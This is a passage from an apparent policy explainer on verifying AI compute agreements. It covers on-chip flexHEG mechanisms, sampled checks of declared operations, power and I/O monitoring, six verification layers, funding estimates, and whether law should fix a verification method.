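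Encryption is a newer problem for monitors outside the chip. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts all its internal connections, so a monitoring device attached to one of them would record only encrypted data unless it had the keys. Making an accelerator more secure can therefore make it harder to monitor from outside.

### Declaring operations and checking a sample

A monitor can learn more about a job without understanding every detail of the chip if the operator has to describe the work. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend for ambitious research, the process would be:

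1. The operator's software declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer of data.
2. The accelerator performs the operation.
3. The checking processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares its answers with the accelerator's.
4. It adds the operation to a graph that records which results came from which data.
5. Software examines the graph to see whether the job follows the rules, for example whether it included weight updates.

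An operator could instead declare the whole job in advance. That works for simple models, but in many large models the parts of the network that run depend on the token, so the operator can't list the exact operations beforehand.

Checking a small sample is enough to catch widespread false declarations. Suppose the processor repeats 1 in 192 operations, chosen at random, and the operator has falsified 100 entries. The chance of finding at least one is:

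1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

With 1,000 false entries, the chance rises to 99.5%. This figure assumes that the operator can't predict which operations the processor will check and that the processor can detect a wrong answer. Random rounding in 4-bit training makes wrong answers harder to detect.

Most of this system could carry over to a new chip. AI accelerators perform a fairly small set of mathematical operations, so one language could describe work on several makers' chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the language and its checks would take about 20 person-years to develop, and that the tools for translating a chip's own instructions into the language would take about four person-years. A new accelerator would probably require changes mainly to the translation tools.

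At Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 gigabyte of records per second, or about 86 terabytes a day. Each checking processor would therefore have to condense its part of the graph, as the log of FLOP counts does. Nobody yet knows how to do this for every kind of rule.

Repeating a sample of the declared operations also can't show that the declaration is complete. If an operator declares 1,000 operations and performs 2,000, all 1,000 declared results may be correct. The monitor needs another way to detect the other 1,000, such as controlling all the data that enters the accelerator or estimating the total work from its power use.

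### Monitoring the whole data centre

External sensors can provide that estimate. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors work out how long the declared jobs should take and how much power they should use, then compare these figures with measurements from the data centre. Unexplained power use, or jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, could point to undeclared work.

Such estimates are imprecise. In a month, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors estimated this to within 10%, they could still miss 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold. As training methods improve, developers can also do more with the computation that inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

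Another option is to monitor only the connections between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all data entering and leaving. Inspectors receive only the hashes. If they later want to check part of the record, the operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and tries to reproduce the declared work.

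The gateway doesn't depend on the accelerator, because data centres nearly always use Ethernet for these connections. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for existing sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without any computation, would let both sides see the hashes, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other controls. Both would still need physical monitoring of the building to be confident that no data leaves by another route.

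The operator would have to store a lot of data, but a large AI company could do it. Chatbots often send each token in a separate package with about 200 bytes of extra text, so a service producing a trillion tokens a day would need to store at least 200 terabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

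This design gives up any direct view of what happens inside. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but not to prevent the work itself. It also moves part of the compatibility problem to the secure facility, which has to reproduce work from every new type of accelerator. The facility could use the same chips, but inspectors may not trust them. Converting the operator's code for other chips takes effort, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that imitating one chip in software on another could require roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

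### Combining six layers

Since each approach has different weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several together. They describe six "layers," each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. A new accelerator would mainly affect the three that rely on hardware.

| Layer | Main weakness | Effect of a new accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Flaws in silicon, and suppliers that one side doesn't trust | Designers must include the features and experts must examine them again |
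| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Taps may need to be faster |
| Power and other physical sensors | Imprecise estimates | Inspectors need new models of normal behaviour |
| Whistleblower programmes | They depend on employees' willingness to report | Little |
| Interviews with staff | Employees may lie convincingly | Little |
| National intelligence | Other states can't easily check the evidence | Little |

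On-chip features could eventually give the most precise results, but serious flaws might be impossible to repair. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. External devices are easier to replace and can come from suppliers chosen for their security, but precise measurements might require one device per accelerator. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. If the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips counted by Epoch AI were all in racks of 72, inspectors would need about 280,000 devices instead of 20 million.

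Two of the layers would send much of their data to "trusted clusters," small groups of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side provides and operates the computers so that it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building to protect its models. Inspectors would also visit data centres to check for tampering and undeclared equipment.

Using several layers protects against one of them becoming outdated, but it protects less well if a new accelerator makes all the technical layers less reliable at once. Suppose each of six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation. Together they would miss 1.6% of violations. If a new chip made the three technical layers useless for a year, the other three would miss 12.5% during that year.

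The human layers therefore matter most just after a new chip arrives. They work at present because developing frontier AI takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. As AI does more of this work, fewer employees may know enough to report a violation.

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that both the on-chip and the external technical layers could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

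### Will flexHEGs be ready by 2027?

Large-scale deployment of the full flexHEG design in 2027 looks very unlikely. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a retrofit would take two to four years, which means between April 2027 and April 2029. Their estimate assumes that a major project started immediately and that the parts were easy to integrate. If the parts were hard to integrate, chip makers would have to build the design into their chips, which would take longer.

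The project would also need more money than the known grants provide. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for its separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration, and they put the total cost at $10 million to $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec. At $200,000 per person-year, these grants would pay for about 20 person-years.

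Longview Philanthropy later offered a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, prioritising firmware and retrofits that could be ready within one to five years. It also considered funding a new organisation to produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. That would be a big step forward but well short of large-scale deployment. IFP, an American think tank, has called for a publicly funded research programme.

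The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in 2025 measures power use in detail, so it tests one of the more portable measurements. It doesn't test whether a checking processor can follow a frontier training run or whether an enclosure can protect one.

Some related features are arriving sooner because customers and governments want them for other reasons. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls and demand for model security to drive development, and NVIDIA's encrypted racks and location software fit that prediction. But a state that doesn't trust NVIDIA would need a more open design.

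### Should the law name a method?

A law can also avoid depending on one chip design by stating what a mechanism must achieve and letting companies choose how. CSET recommends this for the first stage of location checks. US officials would then decide whether to require a particular method. The main advantage is that NVIDIA and Google could each use what works on their own chips and change it when a new generation arrives. Officials would also get evidence about several methods before deciding. The 2022 export limit on link speed shows the danger of fixing a detail too early.

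However, this approach lets companies choose a cheap method that barely meets the requirement. Officials then have to judge each company's method, and results from different companies may be hard to compare. A fixed method is easier to inspect, and a company knows in advance whether it complies.

The case for fixing the method is strongest in a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties could agree on the same monitoring devices, with simple, public designs that every side can examine. If each state chose its own device, the others would have to check every device for hidden functions. But with a shared device, every change needs a new agreement.

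FIPS 140, the HSM standard, is a compromise between the two. It sets requirements and tests but lets manufacturers choose their own designs. It has lasted through several generations of hardware, though certification can be slow. A similar standard for accelerators would probably suit domestic rules, where one government can settle disputes about whether a method is good enough.

A rule that specifies an outcome but leaves the method open can still go out of date if that outcome is a proxy for something else, as training compute is for risk. Baker and colleagues recommend periodically reassessing thresholds based on such proxies.
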